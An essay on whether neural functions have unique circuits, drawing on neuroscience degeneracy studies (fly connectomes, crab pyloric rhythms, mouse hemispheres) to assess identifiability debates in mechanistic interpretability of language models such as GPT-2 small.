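### Where in the brain is a function?

Scientists have debated for about two centuries whether one part of the brain does one job. Ozkirli and colleagues trace the debate to Franz Joseph Gall, who divided the cortex into organs for 27 mental faculties, and Marie Jean Pierre Flourens, who held that all areas contribute to every function. Studies of brain damage at first favoured Gall's view. The discoveries of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, for example, tied language to particular regions.

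In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed pieces of rats' cortex and tested the rats in mazes. The number of errors they made depended more on how much cortex he had removed than on where, which suggested that the parts could substitute for one another. Critics replied that rats find their way by sight, touch and smell, so a lesion almost anywhere takes away something useful. If the critics were right, the maze was too coarse a test to show which part did what.

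Simulations of a fly's nervous system have produced both Lashley's pattern and its opposite. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, used connectomes, which map all the neurons in a nervous system and their connections. In a model of part of the nerve cord, with 2,488 neurons, it hardly mattered which neurons they removed. Removing 276 neurons lowered a score for the motor response, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.49 when a search algorithm selected them and by 0.50 when they were chosen at random. In a model of the whole central nervous system, with 176,422 neurons, removing 62,844 neurons selected by a search lowered the score by only 0.007, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 0.727 on average.

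The nerve-cord model treated all neurons as excitatory because it had no data on which ones inhibit others. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore regard the result as describing the model, without showing that it holds in flies. The same caution applies to any finding that function is spread evenly through a network, because a crude model or test can make function look evenly spread when it isn't.

### Many settings, one rhythm

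The best-known evidence for degeneracy in neural circuits comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, where a small group of neurons fires in a fixed, repeating order called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reduced this circuit to three kinds of neuron and simulated more than 20 million versions of it. They varied the properties of each kind of neuron and the strengths of seven synapses, the connections between neurons.

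Paclet and Duprat recount that Prinz and colleagues scored every version against 15 criteria drawn from biological recordings. About 2% of the versions, or around 400,000 circuits, met all 15. Synaptic strengths varied by a factor of about 100 among these circuits, but one synapse was consistently weak.

Later models also show that circuits with very different parameters can behave alike. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, all the circuits in one database had the same firing order, yet seven of their 15 parameters varied across more than 94% of their allowed ranges.

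Simulations show which settings could work, but not which ones animals have. The abstract of *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* concludes only that animals could vary considerably. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether real circuits vary so widely and whether a database of simulations is the right way to find out. Bernard (2023) writes in *Brain's Best Kept Secret* that recordings have confirmed that animals with the same rhythm differ in the underlying structure.

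Prinz and colleagues simulated each circuit in only one condition, so their survey could not show whether the successful circuits would still behave alike under stress. Bernard notes that as the temperature rises, the rhythm remains stable in some real animals but not in others.

Onasch and Gjorgjieva (2020), in *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability*, studied this systematically in a simpler model. Each circuit had two neurons that inhibited each other and so fired in turn. They started with 750 model neurons, which form 281,625 pairs, and found that about half of the pairs could alternate regularly with suitable synapse strengths. They then took 7,690 working circuits and gradually strengthened or weakened each type of ion channel (the pores that carry electric current into and out of a neuron). Circuits that had behaved almost identically could respond very differently.

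Onasch and Gjorgjieva could also detect differences in the circuits' balance of channels and synapses just by observing how the output changed under various disturbances. Experiments may therefore be able to reveal variation that doesn't show in the normal output.

The gastric mill circuit in crabs drives the teeth in their stomachs. Researchers can start its rhythm either by stimulating a particular neuron or by applying a peptide, a short chain of amino acids. The two rhythms are comparable, but different neurons and mechanisms produce them. In an experiment on living tissue described by Paclet and Duprat, Powell and colleagues (2021) found that a hormone affected the two rhythms differently.

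By adding artificial currents to living neurons, Powell and colleagues showed that the hormone acted on the same current in the same neuron both times. The different outcomes must therefore have come from the mechanisms that produced the rhythms, rather than from the hormone acting on different targets. A signal from a sensory neuron affected both rhythms in much the same way, so a researcher who tested only that signal would have found no difference.

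Paclet and Duprat infer that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a disturbance, not a property of the system alone, much as a substance is soluble only in relation to some solvent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly defines identifiability as depending on both the network and the questions a researcher asks.

### Two cases of inference from silencing

When several parts can support a function, switching one off can make it seem more or less important than it is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from zebra finches, based on work by Otchy and colleagues (2015). Temporarily silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts the bird's singing at once. Destroying the region also disrupts the song, but the song then recovers.

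A researcher who only silenced the region would probably conclude that the song depends on it, while one who tested the birds long after the damage might conclude that the region plays no part. Hu and colleagues argue that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does. The recovery shows that the rest of the brain can eventually produce the song, but not that a second song circuit was ready before the damage, because the remaining circuits may have needed time to readjust.

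Only part of this applies to language models. Their weights don't change when a researcher ablates a component, so they can't recover over several days, and any self-repair must happen within a single run. But sudden loss can disturb them in a similar way. An intervention that stops a function may only have removed a background signal that other parts rely on, as with the 12 neurons that Yavuz set to zero.

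The second case, from Li and colleagues (2016), concerns how mice plan movements. The mice had to wait before moving, and while they waited, the activity of neurons in both halves of a frontal brain area predicted the movement. Hu and colleagues describe three possible arrangements. Each hemisphere might maintain the activity by itself, the two might depend on each other, or either might be able to maintain it and pass it to the other.

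These arrangements lead to different predictions. If each hemisphere worked in isolation, nothing could restore a silenced one's activity. If the two depended on each other, silencing one should disrupt both. If either could maintain the plan alone and they were connected, a silenced hemisphere should recover with help from the other, unless both had been silenced.

Li and colleagues found that when they briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to its course once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both, activity did not recover by the end of the delay. They inferred that the hemispheres are partly redundant modules, each able to maintain the plan and restore it in the other.

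This is better evidence of parallel mechanisms than the circuit searches have produced for GPT-2 small. Both hemispheres were active in the undamaged brain, and the plan survived the loss of either. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, had no direct evidence that their circuits A and B were both active in normal operation, and the network did worse than guessing without the edges of A.

Li and colleagues' experiment also shows why testing one part at a time isn't enough. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* (2020) connects degeneracy with superadditive effects, in which two lesions together do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. But parallel mechanisms and backups can both produce this effect, and observing the undamaged system helps to tell them apart.

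### When robustness comes from the model

Apparent redundancy can also come from the equations that scientists choose. In 2016 Karin and colleagues described a property they called dynamical compensation in models of hormones and blood sugar. A system that starts in a steady state with no input has this property for a parameter s if changing s never affects its output, whatever input follows. They proposed it as a design principle that makes the body robust.

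Villaverde and Banga (2018), in *Dynamical compensation in biological systems as a particular case of structural non-identifiability*, noticed that this is nearly the definition of a parameter that no measurement of the output can determine. A simplified example shows how the two ideas meet. Let s be the body's sensitivity to insulin and Z the amount of tissue that produces insulin. Suppose that blood sugar, G, depends only on their product, P = sZ, and that the tissue grows at the rate Z × g(G), where g is some function of blood sugar. Multiplying both sides by s gives:

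rate of growth of P = P × g(G)

The parameter s has dropped out, so if the steady state fixes P, blood sugar responds to a meal in the same way whatever the value of s. A physiologist can describe this as tissue growth making up for low sensitivity, while a statistician can say that s and Z are not separately identifiable from blood sugar and that the model needs only P.

Villaverde and Banga analysed the four models that Karin and colleagues had used. In the two with dynamical compensation, the parameters in question were unidentifiable. In the other two, the output returned to the same steady state but could take a different path there, and the parameters were identifiable. Villaverde and Banga warn that a parameter that can change a thousandfold without any effect may have no meaning, in which case the apparent robustness results from a badly chosen model. They suggest reformulating the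 model or measuring more quantities.

Their argument leaves open the possibility that compensation is real. If doctors can measure insulin sensitivity and tissue separately, and they find that people with half the sensitivity have twice as much tissue, then something in the body is compensating. From blood sugar readings alone, they can't tell whether s stands for anything. The mathematics is the same either way, so only further measurements can decide.

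Similarly, when a circuit search finds many lists of edges with the same score, the lists may be more detailed than the test results support. A coarser description could then remove the ambiguity without leaving out anything the test measured, as replacing a + b with c did in the earlier identifiability example.

### How many circuits can make a fly walk?

The number of sufficient circuits in a nervous system can depend on the tolerance a researcher allows. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this with a published 4,604-neuron simulation of a walking fly. An earlier study had reduced the simulation to 148 neurons: the one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons, and three interneurons (numbered 277, 617 and 1167), which connect other neurons.

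To test a reduced circuit, Mahdavi and colleagues measured how rhythmically the motor neurons fired and how much the score fell, on average, compared with the full simulation. They repeated this for 32 random draws of the simulation's parameters that the search had not used. A circuit counted as sufficient if its average loss was within a tolerance ε and it rarely failed altogether. All the circuits below also include the stimulus neuron and the motor neurons:

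| Other neurons kept | Average loss | Sufficient at ε = 0.05 | Sufficient at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.912 | no | no |
| 277, 617, 1167 | 0.017 | yes | yes |
| any two of 277, 617, 1167 | 0.912 | no | no |
| 277, 617, 86 | 0.078 | no | yes |
| a different set of four | 0.090 | no | yes |
| 277, 617, 1167, 86 | 0.0004 | yes | yes |

At the stricter tolerance, the searches found only one minimal circuit, the published one. At the looser tolerance, there were at least three different circuits with 148 or 149 neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that degeneracy here depends on the tolerance as well as the circuit.

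But the circuits that pass at 0.10 aren't equally good. A yes-or-no test puts a loss of 0.017 in the same category as one of 0.090. Publishing the three circuits with their scores would show readers that one is clearly the best on average, so part of the non-uniqueness comes from discarding the scores. Even that circuit had a loss of 0.332 in the worst of the 32 draws, which can't be seen from its average. Adding neuron 86 reduced that loss to 0.004.

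Whether a neuron is necessary also depends on which other neurons are present. Neuron 1167 is necessary in the published circuit only because that circuit leaves out neuron 86. Removing 1167 destroys the rhythm, but putting 86 in its place restores most of it.

Neurons that looked alike were not interchangeable in this model either, so anatomical similarity did not make them strictly redundant. Each of the three interneurons has a partner of the same type on the other side of the body, but replacing any of the three with its partner was as bad as deleting it. This may be because the simulated stimulus enters on one side.

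The evidence for a unique circuit at the stricter tolerance is limited. Mahdavi and colleagues did not test all of the roughly 15 billion ways to choose three neurons from the 4,459 that the search could remove, and they do not claim that the circuit is unique among all the possibilities. They also limit their conclusions to the simulation, since what is enough to make a model walk may not be enough to make a real fly walk.

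Changing the task also changed the circuit. In one search, the circuit had to preserve the average rhythm of the active motor neurons, and in another it had to keep enough individual motor neurons oscillating. Apart from the stimulus and motor neurons, which every circuit had to include, the best circuits used 11 different neurons in total and shared only three.

Paclet and Duprat give a similar example from a simulated spinal cord with 12 neurons and two muscles that move an elbow. A much reduced circuit can produce smooth movements, though over a smaller range, but only the complete circuit reproduces the three-part burst of muscle activity that accompanies fast movements. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, circuits that had to match all the output probabilities overlapped more than circuits that only had to give the right answer. A claim about how many circuits can produce a behaviour is therefore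 incomplete unless it specifies the task and the permitted error.

### Do the brain findings apply to one trained network?

Much of the evidence about brains concerns differences between individuals. Bernard writes that neuroscientists usually assume a single rule, y = f(x), where x is what they vary and y is what they measure. In a degenerate system, each animal i has its own rule, y = fᵢ(x), so averaging across animals can hide what happens in each one. Bernard compares this to an imprecise machine that computes the square root of 4, returning values near 2 half the time and near −2 the other half. The average is close to 0, which isn't a square root of 4.

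But each fᵢ is still a definite rule for one animal, and a trained language model corresponds to one animal. The closest counterpart to Prinz and colleagues' survey would be training many networks on one task and comparing them, not searching one network for several circuits.

Prinz and colleagues kept the same kinds of neuron and the same set of possible synapses, and changed their properties and strengths. Many of the 400,000 successful simulations might therefore have the same circuit diagram with different connection strengths. In interpretability, by contrast, a circuit is a selection of parts and connections, so a disagreement between two lists of edges is about which connections belong in the diagram.

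The comparison works better for redundancy within one animal, which Ozkirli and colleagues distinguish from differences between animals. The mouse hemispheres are a good example because both are active together. The gastric mill is a less clear example because its circuit has two mechanisms for one rhythm, but different triggers start them, so only one may be at work on any given occasion. Similarly, an artificial model might copy a word after one prompt and recall the same word from memory after another, and its behaviour on each prompt could still have a unique explanation.

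Brains and language models are also redundant for different reasons. Animals get injured, and their bodies have to keep working as the temperature changes, so natural selection can favour parts that don't all fail together. Self-repair in language models may be just a by-product.

Researchers can examine an artificial network far more thoroughly than a brain. Onasch and Gjorgjieva used simulations partly because recording every component of a living circuit is harder than recording its output. Anyone who has a language model's weights can copy it, remove a part, restore it and rerun the same prompt with nothing else changed. Even this access does not guarantee a unique explanation, since Méloux and colleagues searched tiny XOR networks exhaustively and still found more than one.

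### The best case for expecting redundancy

The strongest argument from neuroscience rests on the number of adjustable quantities in a network. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that a neural circuit has many more of these than its output has dimensions, so different internal arrangements are bound to give the same output. The argument also applies to language models, which have an even larger surplus, whether or not their history resembles that of brains. When a method reports only one arrangement, the output cannot justify choosing it over the others.

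The choice can lead to false predictions. Someone who thought that only the left hemisphere maintained a mouse's plan would expect the plan to vanish if that hemisphere were silenced. Someone who averaged over animals might recommend a treatment that suits none of them. Bernard argues that scientists should treat such variation as data, not noise. On this view, a good explanation would describe the whole range of arrangements and how each responds to disturbance, and a single circuit would be only one sample from that range.

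The argument is sound about the arrangements that could produce a behaviour, but it shows much less about a network whose arrangement is already fixed. Some 400,000 settings give the same rhythm, but this doesn't show how many mechanisms any one of them contains. Similarly, surplus parts make it likely that a single network can be described in several ways, but not that it contains parallel mechanisms.

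Part of the argument still holds. If a system has two working mechanisms, an account that mentions only one is false about that system, however well that mechanism performs alone. The mouse experiment is a convincing example. Two mechanisms can also be equivalent for one output or disturbance and different for another, so there may be no single number of mechanisms to report.

But the neuroscientists who established these cases kept testing after they had two candidates. Powell and colleagues checked that the hormone had the same target in both rhythms before attributing the difference to the mechanisms. Li and colleagues silenced one hemisphere and then both, because rival accounts predicted different results. Anyone who cites brains to argue that a language model has several circuits for one behaviour should expect to provide the same kind of evidence. Even Bernard, who regards degeneracy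 as central to how brains work, accepts that some parts may have no substitute, so the amount of redundancy has to be established separately for each function.

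## Why do some researchers demand a unique explanation, and why do others not?

Researchers can agree about every experiment on circuits and still disagree about whether it matters that several circuits pass the tests. A researcher who wants to know what happens inside the network may demand a single explanation, while one who wants to predict and control its behaviour may accept any explanation that helps.

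### One network, one algorithm

Realists hold that a trained network runs a particular algorithm and that interpretability researchers should try to find it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends a version of this view. It uses the term "ur-explanation" for the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of the structures the network has learned. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, whereas ordinary faithfulness compares only the outputs.

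The realist case for uniqueness has three premises:

- A network that generalises well has an ur-explanation.
- A good explanation matches the ur-explanation.
- There is only one ur-explanation.

If all three are true, two explanations that disagree about the steps can't both be good.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. Satellite navigation depends on the theory of relativity, and it would be a miracle if a theory far from the truth gave such accurate predictions, so relativity is probably close to the truth. In an appendix to a longer version of their paper, they apply this reasoning both to networks and to researchers' explanations of them. Networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen, so their internal structures probably correspond to something in the world. If a researcher's explanation accurately predicts a network's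 activations at every layer, and interventions confirm what those activations represent, the explanation probably corresponds to what the network does.

They conclude that ur-explanations exist and are unique, but the argument supports only their existence. A network's success suggests that it has learned some real structure, but not that it has only one mechanism for each task, because a network with two parallel mechanisms could predict just as well.

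The argument also depends on wrong explanations being likely to fail the test, which they aren't always. Sutter and colleagues' most complex alignment maps matched an algorithm to untrained language models that couldn't do the task, so success with such maps is unsurprising even when the explanation is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter test by requiring a match at every layer, which would settle some cases. For the hypothetical XOR network that fits two algorithms, only the longer description that includes both would pass.

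A simpler reason to think that the truth about a network is unique is that true statements can't contradict one another. This realist argument supports looking for one complete account, but not expecting one smallest circuit, because a complete account includes every redundant part. For the network with components A, B, C and D, the complete account is the rule "A, or B, or both C and D", and a realist has no reason to prefer {A} to {B}.

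*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves open the realist view that a network runs one true algorithm, but points out that a researcher who claims to have found that algorithm needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. Realists therefore have the most reason to care about identifiability.

### Rival explanations and understanding

Méloux and colleagues mention a psychological reason for wanting a single explanation. People like explanations that fit separate observations into one coherent story, and they want definite conclusions, a desire psychologists call the need for cognitive closure. Incompatible explanations leave the question open. If an explanation is meant to give understanding, having several can defeat that purpose.

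However, a satisfying explanation can be wrong. Someone who has read only about {A} has a simple explanation of the four-component network, but will wrongly expect the behaviour to stop if A is removed. The rule that covers all four components is also a single coherent explanation. So the need for understanding is a reason to resolve conflicts between explanations, but not to leave out redundant components.

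However, a complete account, covering every redundant part of a language model, could be true and still give people little understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components.

### Three harms

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the pragmatic view that explanations are useful models of a network and that no single one is correct for every purpose. It still treats identifiability as critical, because it attributes three practical harms to non-identifiability.

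Some researchers demand a unique explanation because they worry about poor generalisation. Explanations that fit the same data equally well can make very different predictions about new data, and the choice between them often depends on unchecked assumptions. This danger is real, but rival explanations don't always disagree about the cases that matter. Uniqueness doesn't remove the danger either. If a researcher considers three candidates and only one passes, it is unique among the three but may still fail on new inputs.

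Another reason to want a unique explanation is that when many explanations fit, small differences in the data or the search procedure can determine which one a researcher finds. Chen and colleagues got different circuits when they changed only the order in which a search visited attention heads. But results can also vary because a researcher used too little data, even if one circuit is the best, so instability alone doesn't show that several circuits are equally good. More data would help in the first case but not in the second.

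The last is false discovery. The more candidates a method can choose from, the more likely it is that a spurious one will fit.

### Explanations of random networks

The paper's title refers to a demonstration of false discovery in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal predicted the emotional content. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

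The equivalent for a neural network is to run an interpretability method on a copy with random weights, which can't have learned anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random copies, then calculates:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

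With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the trained one.

The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple models that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an older language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They did much better than guessing at every layer. But the trained model did not beat its random copies by a statistically significant margin at any layer, although the gap grew in later layers. In identifying parts of speech, the trained model did significantly better than its random copies only in the middle layers.

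A third experiment, which had a more positive result, used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. The word embeddings, the numbers the model first uses to represent each word, already accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than that, so training had added something.

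These results are a good reason to compare a trained network with random networks rather than with guessing, but they are weak evidence about uniqueness. Even in a random network, different words produce different activations, so a probe can learn which words tend to occur in positive reviews. The activations do contain that information, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes whether a review is positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself treats this mismatch between measurement and claim as a separate problem from non-identifiability.

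Sutter and colleagues' untrained models are more relevant, because an entire algorithm fitted them even though they did not run it. But a comparison with random networks can only rule out explanations that would fit almost any network, so it can't help us choose between two circuits that both depend on what the network has learned, such as {A} and {B}.

### Is prediction and control enough?

Pragmatists treat explanations as tools for prediction and control. If two explanations serve these purposes equally well, there is no benefit in choosing between them, so pragmatists don't require a unique one.

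In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for AI safety. The team would measure its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for its larger goals. The paper recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, and developing new ones only when those fail. This is a research strategy, not an argument about uniqueness, but if researchers measure progress by success on a proxy task, finding a second explanation that works equally well is not a failure.

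*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) replies that pragmatists can't avoid the question. Success on a proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal.

A researcher who wants to predict what a model will do with ordinary text needs more than an explanation that perfectly fits one kind of sentence. In the name-completion task, for example, a researcher who tests GPT-2 small only on ABBA sentences, where the answer is the first name, can't tell whether the model copies the first name or the name that occurs once. These two explanations predict different answers for BABA sentences, where the correct name comes second.

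A pragmatist could answer that the proxy was badly chosen and should have included both word orders, ABBA and BABA. This is fair, but it accepts the point about evidence, because the reason to add BABA sentences is to rule out a rival explanation.

A pragmatist needs all the explanations that pass the tests to imply the same answer to every question that matters for the goal. A unique explanation meets this condition automatically, but so can many explanations that differ only in ways irrelevant to the goal. Joshi and colleagues take a similar view, suggesting that different uses, such as steering a model and editing its knowledge, may need different degrees of uniqueness.

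People often don't know in advance which questions will matter. Joshi and colleagues think that a method that works without identifiability may be enough for exploration, but that anyone who relies on a model where safety is critical will have to ask why the method works and when it will stop working. Pragmatists could reply that testing the method under many conditions would show when it will stop working, without a unique explanation. The strength of this reply depends on how well the tests cover the conditions in which people will use the model.

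### An illusion or a discovery?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that researchers can control a network's behaviour without finding out how the network works. They studied interchange interventions that change activations along only one direction, such as one found by distributed alignment search.

They illustrated the problem with a tiny network that takes a number x and outputs the same number. It has three hidden neurons:

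h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The neuron h₁ changes with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but never changes. In normal operation, the input affects the output only through h₃.

Suppose the input is 1, so the three neurons have the values (1, 0, 1). A researcher then copies in a value from a run on the input 5, but only along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ increase together. The sum h₁ + h₂ must rise from 1 to 5, so the intervention adds 2 to each and the neurons become (3, 2, 1). The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5.

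The direction therefore gets a perfect score on interchange interventions, although h₃ never changed. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In their account, the intervention activates a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use. The pathway is not a backup mechanism, because nothing has been damaged.

Makelov and colleagues reported a similar case in GPT-2 small. A direction inside an MLP block seemed to carry information about the order of the names, although Wang and colleagues had found that this block contributed very little to the task. Makelov and colleagues also argued that such directions probably exist in every MLP block between two components that communicate a feature. They found it implausible that all these blocks really represent the feature.

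Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. They regard the toy network as a case in which one computation has several correct descriptions. If s = h₁ + h₂ and d = h₁ − h₂, then 2h₂ = s − d, so:

output = s − d + h₃

In normal operation, s, d and h₃ all equal x, so the network computes x − x + x. The intervention changes s to 5 and leaves the other two at 1, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description, s carries the input, but d normally cancels its effect.

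Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are equivalent. Both give the same output for every change to the three neurons, because they are the same equation in different variables. The disagreement is about which description shows what the network "really" does. We can avoid it by asking which neurons can be removed without changing the output, because both descriptions imply that removing h₁ and h₂ together has no effect, while removing h₃ makes the output zero.

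Wu and colleagues also object to the test for illusions. The test divides a direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't, and intervenes only along the part that can. If this has much less effect than intervening along the whole direction, the direction counts as illusory. When the test is applied to h₃ alone, the output moves from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test classifies h₃ as illusory even though it is the one neuron that produces the output.

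This objection depends on the length of the part of the direction that can affect the output. That part is shorter than the whole direction, and Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to full length. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in the toy network it moves the output all the way to 5. It does the same for the suspect direction made of h₁ and h₂. Both directions pass the test with rescaling and fail without it, so the toy network can't show that the test separates illusions from real findings.

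Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 small is stronger. Interventions in the MLP blocks produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had relied more on how far the logit difference between two names fell. This difference can halve without changing which name the model prefers, and it fell by 46.7% for an MLP direction that rarely changed the answer.

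In Méloux and colleagues' view, people resolved the debate by stating their goals. As they read it, one of Wu and colleagues' arguments is that the explanations are still useful for prediction and control, regardless of how well they describe the mechanism. The goal does change the verdict on the toy network. The direction made of h₁ and h₂ controls the output perfectly, but it is misleading as an account of which neurons normally produce it.

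Wu and colleagues' reply is mostly technical, and they still care about the truth about mechanisms. They describe the supposed illusions as facts about how networks work. They judge an explanation by how well interventions control the model, and even by this standard the MLP direction in GPT-2 small fails, with a success rate of 4.2%.

### Is there one true decomposition?

The toy network has two correct descriptions at the same level of detail. Pluralists point out that networks also have correct descriptions at different levels. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts that holds no matter what a researcher wants to explain.

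Williams and colleagues draw on the life sciences to argue that the best way to divide a neural network depends on the purpose, such as controlling its outputs, understanding how it generalises or detecting deception. A biologist may study an ecosystem, an animal, an organ or a cell, and explanations at different levels can all describe real mechanisms. For example, one explanation may treat the firing of a neuron as a simple step, while another may explain the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels.

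They apply this to feature splitting, where a sparse autoencoder may return one broad feature or several narrower ones, depending on its settings. Researchers often treat this as a problem because they assume that one of the results must be the true set of features. If no level of detail is privileged, it may not be a problem.

The argument works well for explanations at different levels of detail, but it doesn't apply to every disagreement. One biologist can describe a heartbeat in terms of organs and another in terms of cells without conflict. If they disagree about which cells start the beat, the fact that a heartbeat can be described at many levels doesn't make them both right.

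A realist can believe in one underlying algorithm and still accept many ways of summarising it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that the best explanation depends on the concepts its readers already have and on what they want to do with it. For example, someone who wants a guarantee about a model's behaviour needs more precision than someone who wants to make a crude intervention.

### Two forms of mechanics

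Philosophers call a theory "underdetermined" when the evidence fits it and incompatible alternatives equally well. Some scientific theories may be permanently underdetermined, so it might be unreasonable to expect unique explanations from interpretability. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, two formulations of classical physics that make identical predictions but, as they put it, posit different underlying entities.

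It is doubtful whether these are rivals. Consider a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at position x and moving with velocity v. The Lagrangian formulation starts from the kinetic energy minus the potential energy:

L = ½mv² − ½kx²

It leads to one equation, mass × acceleration = −kx. The Hamiltonian formulation uses the momentum p = mv in place of the velocity, and starts from the total energy:

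H = p²/2m + ½kx²

It leads to the position changing at the rate p/m and the momentum changing at the rate −kx. Replacing p with mv turns these two equations into the Lagrangian one, and the same substitution works in reverse.

For a system like this, every claim in one formulation translates into a claim in the other, so they look like two forms of one theory. No measurement of the spring could settle whether momentum is more fundamental than velocity. The two descriptions of the toy network, in terms of the neurons and in terms of s, d and h₃, are related in the same way.

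Many competing explanations in interpretability can't be converted into one another by substitution. For example, no substitution turns {A} into {B}, because they name different parts, and none turns Q into R. Méloux and colleagues don't count explanations as different if they only swap 0 and 1 in a gate's labels, which is a harmless difference. The example from mechanics would justify ignoring other harmless differences of this kind, but not the differences that make uniqueness an issue.

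Another difference from physics is that interpretability researchers can observe a network exactly and intervene on any part of it, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, whereas physicists can't observe everything that might distinguish their theories. If two explanations of a network predict different results for some intervention, a researcher can in principle try it. If their predictions match for every intervention, it is hard to say how they differ as claims about the network. Permanent underdetermination should therefore be rarer than in physics.

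In practice, nobody can try every intervention on a language model, and Méloux and colleagues cite work on the computational difficulty of such searches. Explanations may continue to fit the evidence equally well just because the test that would decide between them would take too much computation or because nobody has thought of it. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

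Joshi and colleagues suggest treating what all the surviving explanations share as the finding. Similarly, a point has different coordinates in Cartesian and polar systems, but its distance from every other point is the same in both. If ten circuits pass the tests and all contain the same attention head, a researcher can report that head with more confidence than any one of the circuits. However, the search may have missed an eleventh circuit that passes without the head.

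### Different questions and rival answers

Explanations that answer different questions are easy to confuse with explanations that give rival answers to the same question. Méloux and colleagues avoid this confusion by defining explanations as incompatible only when they answer the same question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lets researchers choose the interpretability task freely, but holds that the best explanation for the chosen task is an objective matter, whether or not it is unique.

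Some of the disagreements about circuits disappear when each explanation comes with its question:

| Two explanations | Same question? | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| One broad feature; several narrower features | no | yes |
| A circuit that gives the right name; a circuit that matches all the output probabilities | no | yes |
| "{A} is sufficient"; "{B} is sufficient" | yes | yes |
| "{A} is the only sufficient circuit"; "{B} is the only sufficient circuit" | yes | no |
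| "This neuron carries Q"; "this neuron carries R" | yes | no |

The first two rows cover much of what pluralists have in mind. They don't cover Chen and colleagues' circuits A and B in GPT-2 small, which came from the same task, search method and measure of success. They also don't cover the 159 mappings that Méloux and colleagues found in one XOR network.

Different explanations of the same behaviour need not contradict one another. A network with parallel mechanisms would run the same algorithm in two places, and both algorithms describe part of what the hypothetical XOR network does. A contradiction arises when a researcher claims that one explanation is the only one, often just by writing "the circuit".

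In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than the method had shown. In a common case, researchers changed a model's behaviour by intervening on some components, then described those components as the circuit for that behaviour. The proportion is only a rough guide, because the judgements depend on how one reads ordinary verbs such as "encodes".

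Many of these conflicts would disappear if researchers claimed to have found "a sufficient circuit" rather than "the circuit", but their claims would also be less interesting. A sufficient circuit may be only a crude shortcut, like the three-edge path in GPT-2 small. A researcher who wants to say how the network normally produces its answer still has to rule out the alternatives, even if different questions can have different explanations.

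## Which uses of interpretability depend on a unique circuit?

People want to use interpretability to steer models, correct their facts, remove dangerous abilities, watch for bad behaviour and justify decisions. Hardly any of these uses require a behaviour to have exactly one circuit. Some work with any circuit that produces the behaviour, while others require knowing every circuit that does.

In the four-component network, A, B, C and D contribute 2, 2, 1 and 1 to a total that must reach 2, so the minimal sufficient sets are {A}, {B} and {C, D}.

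### Steering

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs to make a behaviour more or less likely. Suppose all four components are off and a developer wants the behaviour. Switching on A is enough, so the developer doesn't need to know about B. The change doesn't have to involve a component that normally takes part. If a fifth component, E, could add to the total but never does, forcing it to contribute 2 also produces the behaviour.

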